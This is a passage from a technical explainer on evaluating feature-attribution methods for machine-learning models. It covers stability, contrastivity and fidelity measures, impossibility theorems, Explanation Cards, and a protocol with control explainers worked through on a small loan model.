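K is the number of classes or features, whichever is smaller. SSM is 1 when only the first singular value is above zero, and reaches its maximum of √K when they are all equal. Three small matrices show how it works:

| Attributions for two classes | σ1 | σ2 | SSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (3, −2) and (−2, 3) | 5 | 1 | 1.02 |
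| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |

The first attribution is stable but the same for both classes. The second distinguishes the classes, but its large positive and negative entries mostly cancel out. The third is as stable as the first and also distinguishes the classes.

The experiments used 100 handwritten digits and 100 ImageNet photographs. The main explainer was a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) with a setting γ that gives extra weight to positive contributions. Raising γ limits how much the relevance scores can grow as they pass back through a layer. The limit on their total absolute size is a factor of

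1 + 2c / (1 − c + γ)

where c is the largest ratio of negative to positive input for any active unit in the layer. If c is 0.9, the factor is about 18 at γ = 0.005 and 5.5 at γ = 0.3. Over three such layers, that is the difference between about 6,000 and 166.

At γ = 0.005, the maps were noisy but class-specific. At γ = 0.3, they were smooth but distinguished classes poorly. SSM was highest at γ = 0.04 on both datasets. The study compared this setting with the ones that scored best on two other measures. Pixel flipping removes the highest-scoring pixels and records how the class score falls, and entropy measures how widely an attribution is spread. The table gives the best setting under each measure, with the median score in brackets. Higher is better for SSM, and lower for the other two.

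| Measure | LRP γ, ImageNet | LRP γ, digits | SmoothGrad noise, ImageNet | SmoothGrad noise, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSM | 0.04 (1.24) | 0.04 (1.18) | 0.32 (1.31) | 0.32 (1.00) |
| Pixel flipping | 0.3 (4.81) | 0.07 (3.53) | 0.1 (4.81) | 0.32 (5.10) |
| Entropy | 0.3 (10.99) | 0.10 (4.61) | 0.03 (11.38) | 0.03 (5.80) |

For SmoothGrad on ImageNet, each of the three measures gave a different optimal noise width. For LRP on ImageNet, pixel flipping and entropy both gave an optimum of γ = 0.3, the value that Maess and colleagues use to illustrate too much smoothing. They advise caution about drawing conclusions from any one measure.

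The trade-off in these experiments also comes partly from the definitions. Sensitivity includes σ1, so it is never smaller than σ1, while stability is 1/σ1. The best median SSM for any explainer was 1.31, so sensitivity was typically at most 31% larger than σ1. When σ1 falls, stability therefore rises and sensitivity almost always falls. Under this definition, adding noise to an attribution can make it more "sensitive" without making it better at distinguishing classes.

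A low SSM is also ambiguous. SmoothGrad's score of 1.00 on digits could mean that its attributions were nearly the same for every class, or that one very large column dominated the matrix. Normalization can produce such a column when gradient entries sum to almost zero and are then divided by that sum. For example, the columns (1, 0) and (50, −49) have an SSM of 1.00 even though they are very different.

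SSM also doesn't measure stability under changes to the input, because it describes one input at a time. An explainer that always returned (1, 0) for one class and (0, 1) for the other would get the maximum two-class score for any input and model. A model with a single logit, such as the loan model, has only one column, so its SSM is always 1. SSM can help users choose an explainer setting for a model with many classes, but it can't replace a stability ratio or a test on counterfactual pairs.

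### When an explanation is informative

The recourse theorem implies that we may have to give up stability in an explanation. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) give a reason to insist on it. They ask whether the recipient of an explanation learns anything about the model beyond the prediction itself.

The recipient of an explanation starts with a set of models they consider possible. Learning the prediction at x rules out every model with a different prediction there. Learning the explanation rules out every remaining model that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation is informative if this second step makes the set of remaining models less complex.

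Their measure of complexity is Rademacher complexity. It involves drawing n random inputs, giving each one a random label of +1 or −1, and finding the function in the set that matches the labels best:

R_n(F) = the expected value of max over f in F of (1/n) · Σ label_i · f(x_i)

A set of functions that can fit any labels has high complexity, R_n. An explanation is informative if it strictly lowers R_n.

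Suppose applicant a, with an income of 1 and a debt of 0.5, knows that the lender's model is linear and gives them a logit of 0.5. Many linear models are still possible. If the applicant then learns that the gradient is (2, −1), only 2·x1 − x2 − 1 remains, so the explanation is highly informative. But if the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1, the gradient is uninformative, because knowing it doesn't limit which labels the remaining functions can fit. Any function that fits the random labels can be bent in a tiny region around a to have the required gradient, without changing its value at the other inputs.

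SHAP uses the model's behaviour over a much wider area, but Günther and colleagues proved that it is also uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. SHAP values at x depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with x. A deep enough tree can fit the random labels inside tiny regions that avoid those inputs. If the tree's depth has a known limit, SHAP becomes informative for large enough n.

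An explanation can also become informative if it comes with a guarantee of local stability. The provider states a radius r and a number L, and guarantees that within r of the input, the attribution changes by at most L times the distance between any two inputs. For the gradient, this limits how quickly the model can curve. By a standard result in calculus,

|h(x′) − h(x) − g(x) · (x′ − x)| ≤ (L/2) · ‖x′ − x‖²

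for any x′ within r of x. The guarantee thus puts an error bar on predictions made from the gradient. In the loan model, L is 2, so the formula allows an error of up to 0.01 when the gradient at a is used to predict b's logit. That is exactly the error the gradient makes.

The same guarantee doesn't help a constant explainer, because it holds for every possible model and so rules none of them out.

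The theorem requires only that L be finite, so it gives no threshold for a good stability ratio. It also requires a guaranteed upper bound on L, and a measured local Lipschitz estimate gives only a lower bound.

### What Explanation Cards add

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, propose publishing such guarantees with each explanation. For a refused loan applicant, a counterfactual explanation might be "increase your savings to this amount". The applicant will probably assume that the advice still works if other details change slightly, and that it would work for similar people. The paper turns these assumptions into two definitions:

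- A counterfactual is stable if the model approves everyone in some box-shaped region around it.
- It is stable around the input if the model refuses everyone in some box around the applicant, and the same change would get all of them approved.

Günther and colleagues proved that, if the model could be any continuous function with outputs between 0 and 1, a counterfactual with neither kind of stability is uninformative. It reveals the decision at one point, and a continuous function can match that decision and still fit any labels at the random inputs. A counterfactual with either kind of stability is informative because the random inputs might all fall inside the box, where the guarantee rules out low scores. The remaining functions then can't fit labels that require low scores.

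A guarantee that the advice still works if the applicant exceeds the target isn't enough by itself, because it covers only a line of inputs, and a random input has no chance of landing exactly on that line.

The theorem's guarantee is informative only if the explanation tells the applicant the limits of the box. If a continuous model scores a counterfactual above the approval threshold, there is always some box around that counterfactual where the model approves everyone, but the box could be too small to matter. Knowing its limits lets the applicant judge whether the guarantee is useful.

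One example card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises an applicant to open a savings account with 100 Deutschmarks. The advice holds for any larger amount as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Changing housing doesn't affect the advice, but a new job might. The same advice applies to similar applicants under 26.5 years old. The provider can read these limits from the tree's branches. A random forest or neural network has no single branch to read them from, so finding a guaranteed region is harder.

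The paper also proved that SHAP becomes informative with a guarantee that each feature's value stays within a stated tolerance. For a model with outputs between 0 and 1, the tolerances only need to add up to less than the output or less than 1 minus the output. This requirement is weak. If the output is 0.6 and the tolerances add up to 0.4, nearby outputs could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1, on either side of an approval threshold of 0.5. The example SHAP card for heart disease relies on the 50 nearest patients in the dataset, which is evidence of stability but not the guarantee the theorem requires.

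### Why complete attributions can miss local behaviour

Even a stable attribution may not answer the user's question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied what attributions reveal about the effect of changing one feature near an input. Their theorem covers explainers that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

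Suppose two models each have one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. As the feature goes from 0 to 2, the first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1. The second's rises from 0 to 2 when the feature is 1, then falls back to 1. Near the input, increasing the feature therefore raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Completeness still gives both an attribution of 1, because it depends only on the difference between the model's outputs at the baseline and the input.

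Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this example. For any behaviour in a neighbourhood of the input and any attribution value, they construct a model that has both, provided that the set of possible models includes certain piecewise linear functions and the baseline lies at least partly outside that neighbourhood. In the worst case, a test based only on the attribution then can't do better than guessing when used to decide which way to move a feature or whether the feature matters at all.

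They also tried to show that the problem is common in a simple family of models, a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that at x = 1 the attribution has the wrong sign for between 25% and 50% of these models if the average of xⁿ over the baseline is between 0.5 and 1. That condition is too weak, because with n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.8, the sign is wrong for only about 2% of the models. The claim holds if the baseline also has an average of zero.

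The experiments are better evidence that the problem matters in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets and explained 20 test examples per network. They then changed each feature by up to 10% of its range to see how the model responded. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing on both tasks. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did better on simple tabular data, but every explainer was close to guessing on images.

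### Whether these results conflict

The theorems use "stable" and "informative" in different senses:

| Work | What has to be stable | What the explanation has to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Fokkema and colleagues | The attribution, at every input | A direction that gets the person a better result |
| Maess and colleagues | The explanation of one input, as the class scores change | Differences between classes |
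| Günther and colleagues, 2025 and 2026 | The explanation, within a stated region | Anything that narrows down the possible models |
| Bilodeau and colleagues | Nothing | The effect of changing a feature near the input |

Fokkema and colleagues show that recourse can make it impossible for an explanation to be continuous at every input. Günther and colleagues show that an explanation may need to be stable in a region around an input to be informative. Both can be true of the same model, because stability near one input doesn't require continuity everywhere. In the picture example, the change needed at x = 0.6 is 0.4, and its stability ratio is at most 1 for any pair of pictures within 0.6 of that input. A provider can guarantee this and still give correct recourse. At x = 0.01, the same guarantee extends only 0.01 in each direction, because the advice reverses at zero.

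Requiring every input to have a low ratio within the same radius would therefore reject correct recourse explanations near such reversals. Requiring providers to state the radius within which each explanation is stable would avoid this. A high ratio near a reversal is a reason to offer the user both options, but not necessarily a reason to replace the explainer.

The disagreement about the gradient seems sharper. Bilodeau and colleagues state that it reliably shows whether a feature matters for small enough changes, while Günther and colleagues call it uninformative for differentiable functions in general. The difference is in what counts as small enough. At x = 0, the function K·x² has a gradient of zero for every K, just like a function that is always zero. Yet for any fixed change in x, however small, a large enough K makes the output move substantially. Bilodeau and colleagues' result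 uses one size of change for a whole set of models, so it fails if the set includes all these functions. It holds if the models share a limit on how fast their gradients change, and the same condition makes the gradient informative in Günther and colleagues' analysis.

An explanation that is formally uninformative can still be useful to the person who gets it. An applicant who matches a counterfactual exactly will get the loan, provided that the lender hasn't changed the model. The formal definition doesn't count this benefit, which concerns a single point. But few applicants will match every detail months later, so the size of the approved region around that point also matters to them.

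Günther and colleagues (2025) conclude that current local explanations are unsuitable for auditing and regulation unless the provider also vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability. The theorems alone don't establish this for every model, since an auditor may know much more about a model than that it is differentiable. But Bilodeau and colleagues tested SHAP and integrated gradients on ordinary trained networks, and both still did little better than guessing. For a specific question, such as whether a higher income would help an applicant, they recommend changing the feature and rerunning the model. This tests the answer directly, but only for the changes someone tries.

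The conflict also arises from differences between models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated, because equally good models may rely on different features. Averaging attributions over many models makes the ranking more stable but loses the order within each group of correlated features. Reporting those features as tied is then more accurate than forcing a ranking.

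## Running and reporting a joint evaluation

A joint evaluation scores each explainer on stability, contrastivity and fidelity, using the same model and inputs throughout. It also scores a few deliberately uninformative explainers, to find out which measures they can do well on. Dembinsky and colleagues note that the field has no standard protocol for evaluating explanations. The protocol below is a proposal, and it can also be used to assess other evaluations.

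### A protocol

1. Choose one model output to explain, such as the logit, and use it for every input. Keep the signs of the attributions. For stability and contrastivity, divide all of an explainer's attributions by a single number, their average length over the test inputs. For fidelity, use the original values.
2. Score the control explainers first. These are a constant attribution, a real attribution with a large number added to every entry, random numbers redrawn for every input, and one fixed vector per predicted class.
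3. Perturb each input slightly, keep the perturbations that leave the decision unchanged, and measure how far the attribution moves. Report the average, the maximum, the radius, the number of perturbations and the share retained.
4. Find a counterfactual pair for each input where possible. Compare the change in attribution across the pair with the change between two inputs that are equally far apart but get the same decision. Report how many inputs had no counterfactual.
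5. Measure infidelity on the kinds of change that matter to the explanation's users. Fix these before anyone sees a score, and include an attribution of all zeros for comparison.
6. Report the scores side by side, with their variation across inputs and across repeated runs.

Dividing by a single number in step 1 removes differences in units. Rescaling each attribution separately to a length of 1 would also remove differences in size, so an attribution that doubled between two neighbouring inputs would count as unchanged.

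The controls come first because they test the measures. If a constant explainer beats every real one on some measure, a good score on that measure doesn't show that an explainer is informative. The *User guidelines* for Quantus, an open-source toolkit of evaluation measures, similarly recommend including a random explanation to check that a measure behaves sensibly in the user's own setting.

A report should state whether the radius in step 3 limits the change to each feature or the size of the whole perturbation. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, defines max-sensitivity over all inputs within a distance r, but estimates it by adding uniform noise between −r and r to each feature. If the distance is Euclidean, such noise on a 224 by 224 colour image typically has a length of about 224r.

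### The loan example

The test inputs are five applicants, listed by (income, debt): a (1, 0.5), b (1.1, 0.5), c (1, 1.2), e (1.5, 0.5) and f (1.5, 1.2). The lender's logit is h = x1² − x2, and the lender refuses only c.

The constant control always returns (1, 1). The shifted control adds 100 to both entries of the gradient, and the random one draws both entries from a standard normal distribution. The control with one vector per class returns (1, 0) for every approval and (−1, 0) for every refusal, so it attributes every decision to income alone.

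The first three columns of scores use the scaling from step 1. "Stability" is the average change in the attribution within a radius of 0.1 around the point a. Infidelity uses the original values, with integrated gradients converted to slopes.

| Explainer | Stability | Change, a to c (decision flips) | Change, e to f (same decision) | Infidelity, a to c | Infidelity, a to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
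| Gradient | 0.032 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.058 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.012 |
| Constant (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.96 | 0.012 |
| Gradient plus 100 | 0.0006 | 0 | 0 | 4,900 | 100 |
| Random (average) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.98 | 0.054 |
| One vector per class | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.012 |
| All zeros | undefined | undefined | undefined | 0.49 | 0.044 |

Three of the controls look more stable than either real explainer, and only the random control looks less stable. Only the explainer with one vector per class shows a gap in contrastivity between the pair that flips and the pair that doesn't. The gradient has no contrastivity, the same as the constant.

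Infidelity separates those two. From a to c, the gradient correctly predicts a fall of 0.7 in the logit, so its infidelity is 0. The constant predicts a rise of 0.7, so its error is 1.4 and its infidelity is 1.4 squared, or 1.96.

Random numbers do better than the constant here because they have the right sign for debt about half the time. An attribution of all zeros does even better, scoring 0.49. Beating the constant is therefore too easy a test, and an explainer should also beat the all-zero attribution.

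The last column shows why a fidelity test needs to change every feature that users might ask about. Only income changes from a to b, and the constant explainer, the explainer with one vector per class, and integrated gradients after conversion all happen to give income a slope of 1. All three therefore score 0.012.

Retention matters little in this example, but it isn't always complete. Every perturbation within 0.1 of a leaves the loan approved. Around c, about 97% of perturbations leave the loan refused, because the nearest approval is only 0.087 away.

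### Different fidelity tests for slopes and amounts

Infidelity treats each attribution entry as a slope. The gradient's entries are already slopes, but integrated gradients gives amounts, which first need to be divided by each feature's distance from the baseline. At a, this turns (1, −0.5) into (1, −1). Without the conversion, the infidelity of integrated gradients from a to c would be 0.12 instead of 0.

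Captum, an attribution library for the PyTorch machine-learning framework, has an option for this conversion. Its *Metrics* documentation calls slopes "local" attributions and amounts "global" ones. It recommends perturbations of any size for slopes, and perturbations that switch features fully on or off for amounts.

Even after the conversion, the two types do well on different tests. The next table gives the average infidelity at a for two kinds of perturbation, each applied to income or debt with equal probability:

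| Attribution at a | Subtract 0.1 | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.00005 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, converted | 0.0041 | 0 |
| Constant (1, 1) | 0.024 | 0.50 |
| All zeros | 0.023 | 0.63 |

When the test sets features to zero, the gradient does no better than the constant, even though it gives the exact slopes at a. A single infidelity ranking of both types would mostly reflect the choice of perturbation. A report should either give both columns or compare explainers only within each type.

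This problem affects *OpenXAI*, a well-known benchmark by Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), which compared attributions of logistic regression models with a reference ranking of the features. On a dataset of credit applications, the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients each had a rank correlation of 1.000 with the reference, while SHAP and gradient times input each had 0.291.

The gradient's perfect score implies that the reference follows the model's coefficients, which are slopes. For logistic regression with a zero baseline, ordinary integrated gradients ranks features exactly as gradient times input does, so the 1.000 score for integrated gradients implies that the benchmark left out the final multiplication by the input. SHAP's low score may be weak evidence about its accuracy, because SHAP values are amounts contributed to the prediction rather than slopes.

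Captum can also multiply the predicted changes by a factor β before comparing them with the actual changes. This makes infidelity independent of the attribution's scale:

β = E[(I · g(x)) · (h(x) − h(x − I))] / E[(I · g(x))²]

The option is off by default. It allows β to be negative, so an attribution with every sign reversed gets the same score as the correct one. With only one perturbation, β removes the error, so the constant's infidelity from a to c drops from 1.96 to 0. Anyone who uses this option should report β and treat a negative value as a failure.

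### Why one combined score is misleading

Suppose an evaluator compares the gradient, integrated gradients and the constant (1, 1). On each measure, the worst of the three gets 0, the best gets 1, and the other is scaled proportionally between them. Averaging stability with the infidelity from a to c gives 0.72 for the gradient and 0.50 for each of the others. The constant scores 0 on fidelity, but its stability score of 1 gives it the same average as integrated gradients.

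If the evaluator adds RIS, the percentage change in the attribution divided by the percentage change in the input, the constant explainer ranks first with 0.67. The gradient gets 0.66 and integrated gradients 0.33. The explainers haven't changed, but stability now has two thirds of the weight.

With equal weights, a constant explainer that scores 1 for stability and 0 for fidelity averages 0.5, which beats every real explainer whose two scores add up to less than 1. Changing the weights moves this threshold, but the constant explainer can still win as long as stability can make up for missing fidelity. It is safer to rule out explainers that don't beat the controls on fidelity, and to use stability only to choose among the rest.

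Adding other kinds of measure doesn't necessarily help detect an uninformative attribution. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses average sensitivity, max-sensitivity and complexity, among others. Complexity is the entropy of the features' shares of the attribution, and lower counts as better. An explainer that always gave all the credit to income would get the best possible score on all three.

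*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* combines its eight metrics into an overall score for each method. It is better to follow OpenXAI's leaderboards, which keep fidelity, stability and fairness in separate tables. Their stability tables treat a logarithm of 0, meaning a ratio of 1, as ideal. This prevents a constant explainer from getting the best score, but an explainer that copies the input would still get a perfect RIS.

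### How well the measures themselves hold up

Few researchers have tested the stability measures. The best-known early attempt is MetaQuantus (2023), a framework of numerical conditions that a good measure should meet. Its creators applied it to ten measures, including max-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate (the largest ratio of attribution change to input change near an input). According to *Meta-evaluating stability measures* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024), the framework produced no clear conclusions.

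Their own study used explanations whose stability they believed they knew in advance. For the first test, they trained a decision tree on 50,000 synthetic images of squares, crosses and circles on textured backgrounds. They built each attribution from the pixels used along the tree's path to its prediction. Max-sensitivity and average sensitivity were both 0.000, as expected.

In the second test, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues replaced the attributions with Gaussian noise and the predictions with uniform noise. They expected a score of 1, but max-sensitivity was 0.011 and average sensitivity was 0.010, so random explanations scored as almost perfectly stable. They concluded that both measures are unreliable. They blamed a rule that keeps only perturbations with a similar prediction, but the formulas in their paper restrict the distance between inputs and don't include predictions.

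The size of the scores suggests a different cause. The distance between two independent random attributions of this kind averages 1.13 for a single pixel and about 14 for 100 pixels. Freshly drawn noise is very unlikely to produce an average of 0.010 without rescaling, so the experiment may have rescaled the attributions or given neighbouring inputs nearly the same noise. The expected score of 1 also has no basis in the definition, since neither measure has an upper limit.

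The first test is weak evidence too. A constant explainer would also have scored 0, and a correct attribution for a decision tree should change when a perturbation sends the input down a different branch. The study doesn't settle whether the measures are reliable, but it shows why an evaluation needs a random control, since a random explainer with a score near 0 is a clear sign that something has gone wrong.

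The random control in the OpenXAI experiments behaved as it should. On the synthetic dataset, with a logistic regression model, the average RIS on a logarithmic scale was:

| Explainer | Log RIS |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.17 |
| Gradient | 2.49 |
| Gradient times input | 2.50 |
| LIME | 9.10 |
| SHAP | 9.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.69 |
| Random | 11.58 |

The three real explainers closest to the random control all use random sampling, so sampling noise has probably inflated their ratios. SmoothGrad was the most stable explainer in the 2022 experiment that introduced RRS and ROS, the ratios relative to the hidden layer and the output. Here it ranks near the bottom, which suggests that its settings matter as much as the method itself.

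More recently, *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* tested its metrics on explanations of a model's uncertainty. Most of the metrics ranked the explanation methods consistently across inputs. A metric can be this repeatable without being valid, since a stability metric would rank a constant explainer first on every input.

Fidelity measures need the same scrutiny. Wickstrøm and colleagues scored three explainers on handwritten digits, once using uniform noise to perturb the images and once using blurring. With noise, the gradient scored best at 20.23 (lower is better) and layer-wise relevance propagation scored worst at 25.19. With blurring, layer-wise relevance propagation scored best at 19.31, ahead of the gradient at 22.96. Both perturbations are common, so an evaluator could decide which explainer wins by picking the perturbation.

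### What the software computes by default

Programs can compute a measure differently even when they use the same name for it. The table compares three ready-made settings for max-sensitivity. The last column gives the largest change each setting allows in the loan model's gradient at a, if the noise can move every feature by up to the stated amount.

| Setting | Perturbations | Noise | Treatment of the attribution | Largest change at a |
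|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantus, default | 200 | 0.2 | none | 0.4 |
| Quantus, introductory tutorial | 10 | 0.1 | absolute values, divided by the largest | 0.056 |
| Captum, default | 10 | 0.02 | change divided by the attribution's size | 0.018 |

The same explainer and model therefore give results that differ by a factor of more than 20. Quantus also has a norm in its denominator that appears in neither the original definition nor the table. In its documentation for average sensitivity, the function's signature gives uniform noise and no normalisation, but the description below it gives Gaussian noise and normalisation. A report should list the program's version number and the settings it actually used.

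The defaults also differ for perturbations that change the prediction. Quantus keeps them when it computes max-sensitivity, but its RIS function returns no value for them. According to Quantus' *Tutorial Handle Changes In Predictions*, users can choose either behaviour for every stability measure. Anyone who discards these cases should count them, because the count is needed to report retention.

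The number of perturbations also affects what a test can find. Approvals cover about 3% of the disc of radius 0.1 around applicant c. The explainer with one vector per class looks perfectly stable there unless a perturbation lands in that 3%. The chance that at least one does is about 25% with ten random perturbations and over 99% with 200.

Quantus's default infidelity measure uses ten perturbations and replaces square patches with black, so it works only for images. Captum lets users supply their own perturbations, which makes it more suitable for data like the lender's.

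OpenXAI offers RIS, RRS and ROS, but its ROS divides by the change in predicted probabilities, whereas the original definition uses logits. Without a reference ranking to compare attributions with, OpenXAI measures fidelity with PGI and PGU, which perturb the features that an attribution ranks as important or unimportant and record how much the predicted probability changes. These scores depend on which features the attribution ranks highest, so they don't check whether its values are correct. The example in OpenXAI's *quick start* computes only RIS, so a user who stops there would have no fidelity score.

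### The 2026 reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey published a ten-item checklist for attribution studies in July 2026, as a proposal and not an agreed standard. The first three items cover the model and the output, the definition of a feature, and the baseline. The next four cover how the explainer represents missing features, its path or sampling strategy, the axioms it satisfies, and its approximation error. The last three concern evidence:

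- the result of at least one sanity check, which randomises the model's weights or the training labels
- at least one fidelity measure and at least one stability measure
- known weaknesses of the method that may apply

The sanity check would detect an explainer that always returns (1, 1), but it wouldn't reliably detect one that returns the model's average gradient for every applicant. The checklist doesn't include control explainers, contrastivity or retention, so a study could meet all ten items without making the comparisons in steps 2 and 4 of the protocol.

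One of its two worked examples also fails to meet its own requirements. It reports an infidelity of 0.012 for SHAP on a credit-risk model, but no stability score. It also uses Gaussian noise, which suits attributions that report slopes, whereas SHAP reports amounts. The 0.012 is hard to interpret without a comparison, because an attribution of all zeros would have scored the same if the noise typically moved the predicted probability by 0.11.

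The other example reports a max-sensitivity of 0.18 for integrated gradients at a radius of 0.02, together with a fidelity score. The 0.18 can't be interpreted without the radius.

### Signs of a misleading report

- The report gives stability scores but no fidelity score. A constant explainer would have done at least as well.
- It has no control explainers, or only a random one. A random control shows that a measure can detect noise, but not that it can detect a constant.
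- It doesn't state the radius. The gradient's max-sensitivity at a is twice the radius, so a small enough radius can make it look as stable as anyone likes.
- It describes the maximum over a few random perturbations as the worst case.
- It leaves out perturbations that changed the decision without saying how many there were.
- An explainer's lead is much larger on max-sensitivity than on RIS. Smaller attributions may account for the difference.
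- The fidelity test uses only the ranking of the features, while the report makes claims about the size or sign of their contributions.
- It ranks slopes and amounts together by infidelity, or gives no score for an attribution of all zeros.
- The overall score includes several stability measures, which gives stability extra weight.
- The evaluator chose the amount of smoothing or the test perturbations after seeing the scores.
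- An explainer scores exactly 0 for instability on every input of a model that isn't linear. It may be ignoring the input, or the perturbations may be too small to affect it.
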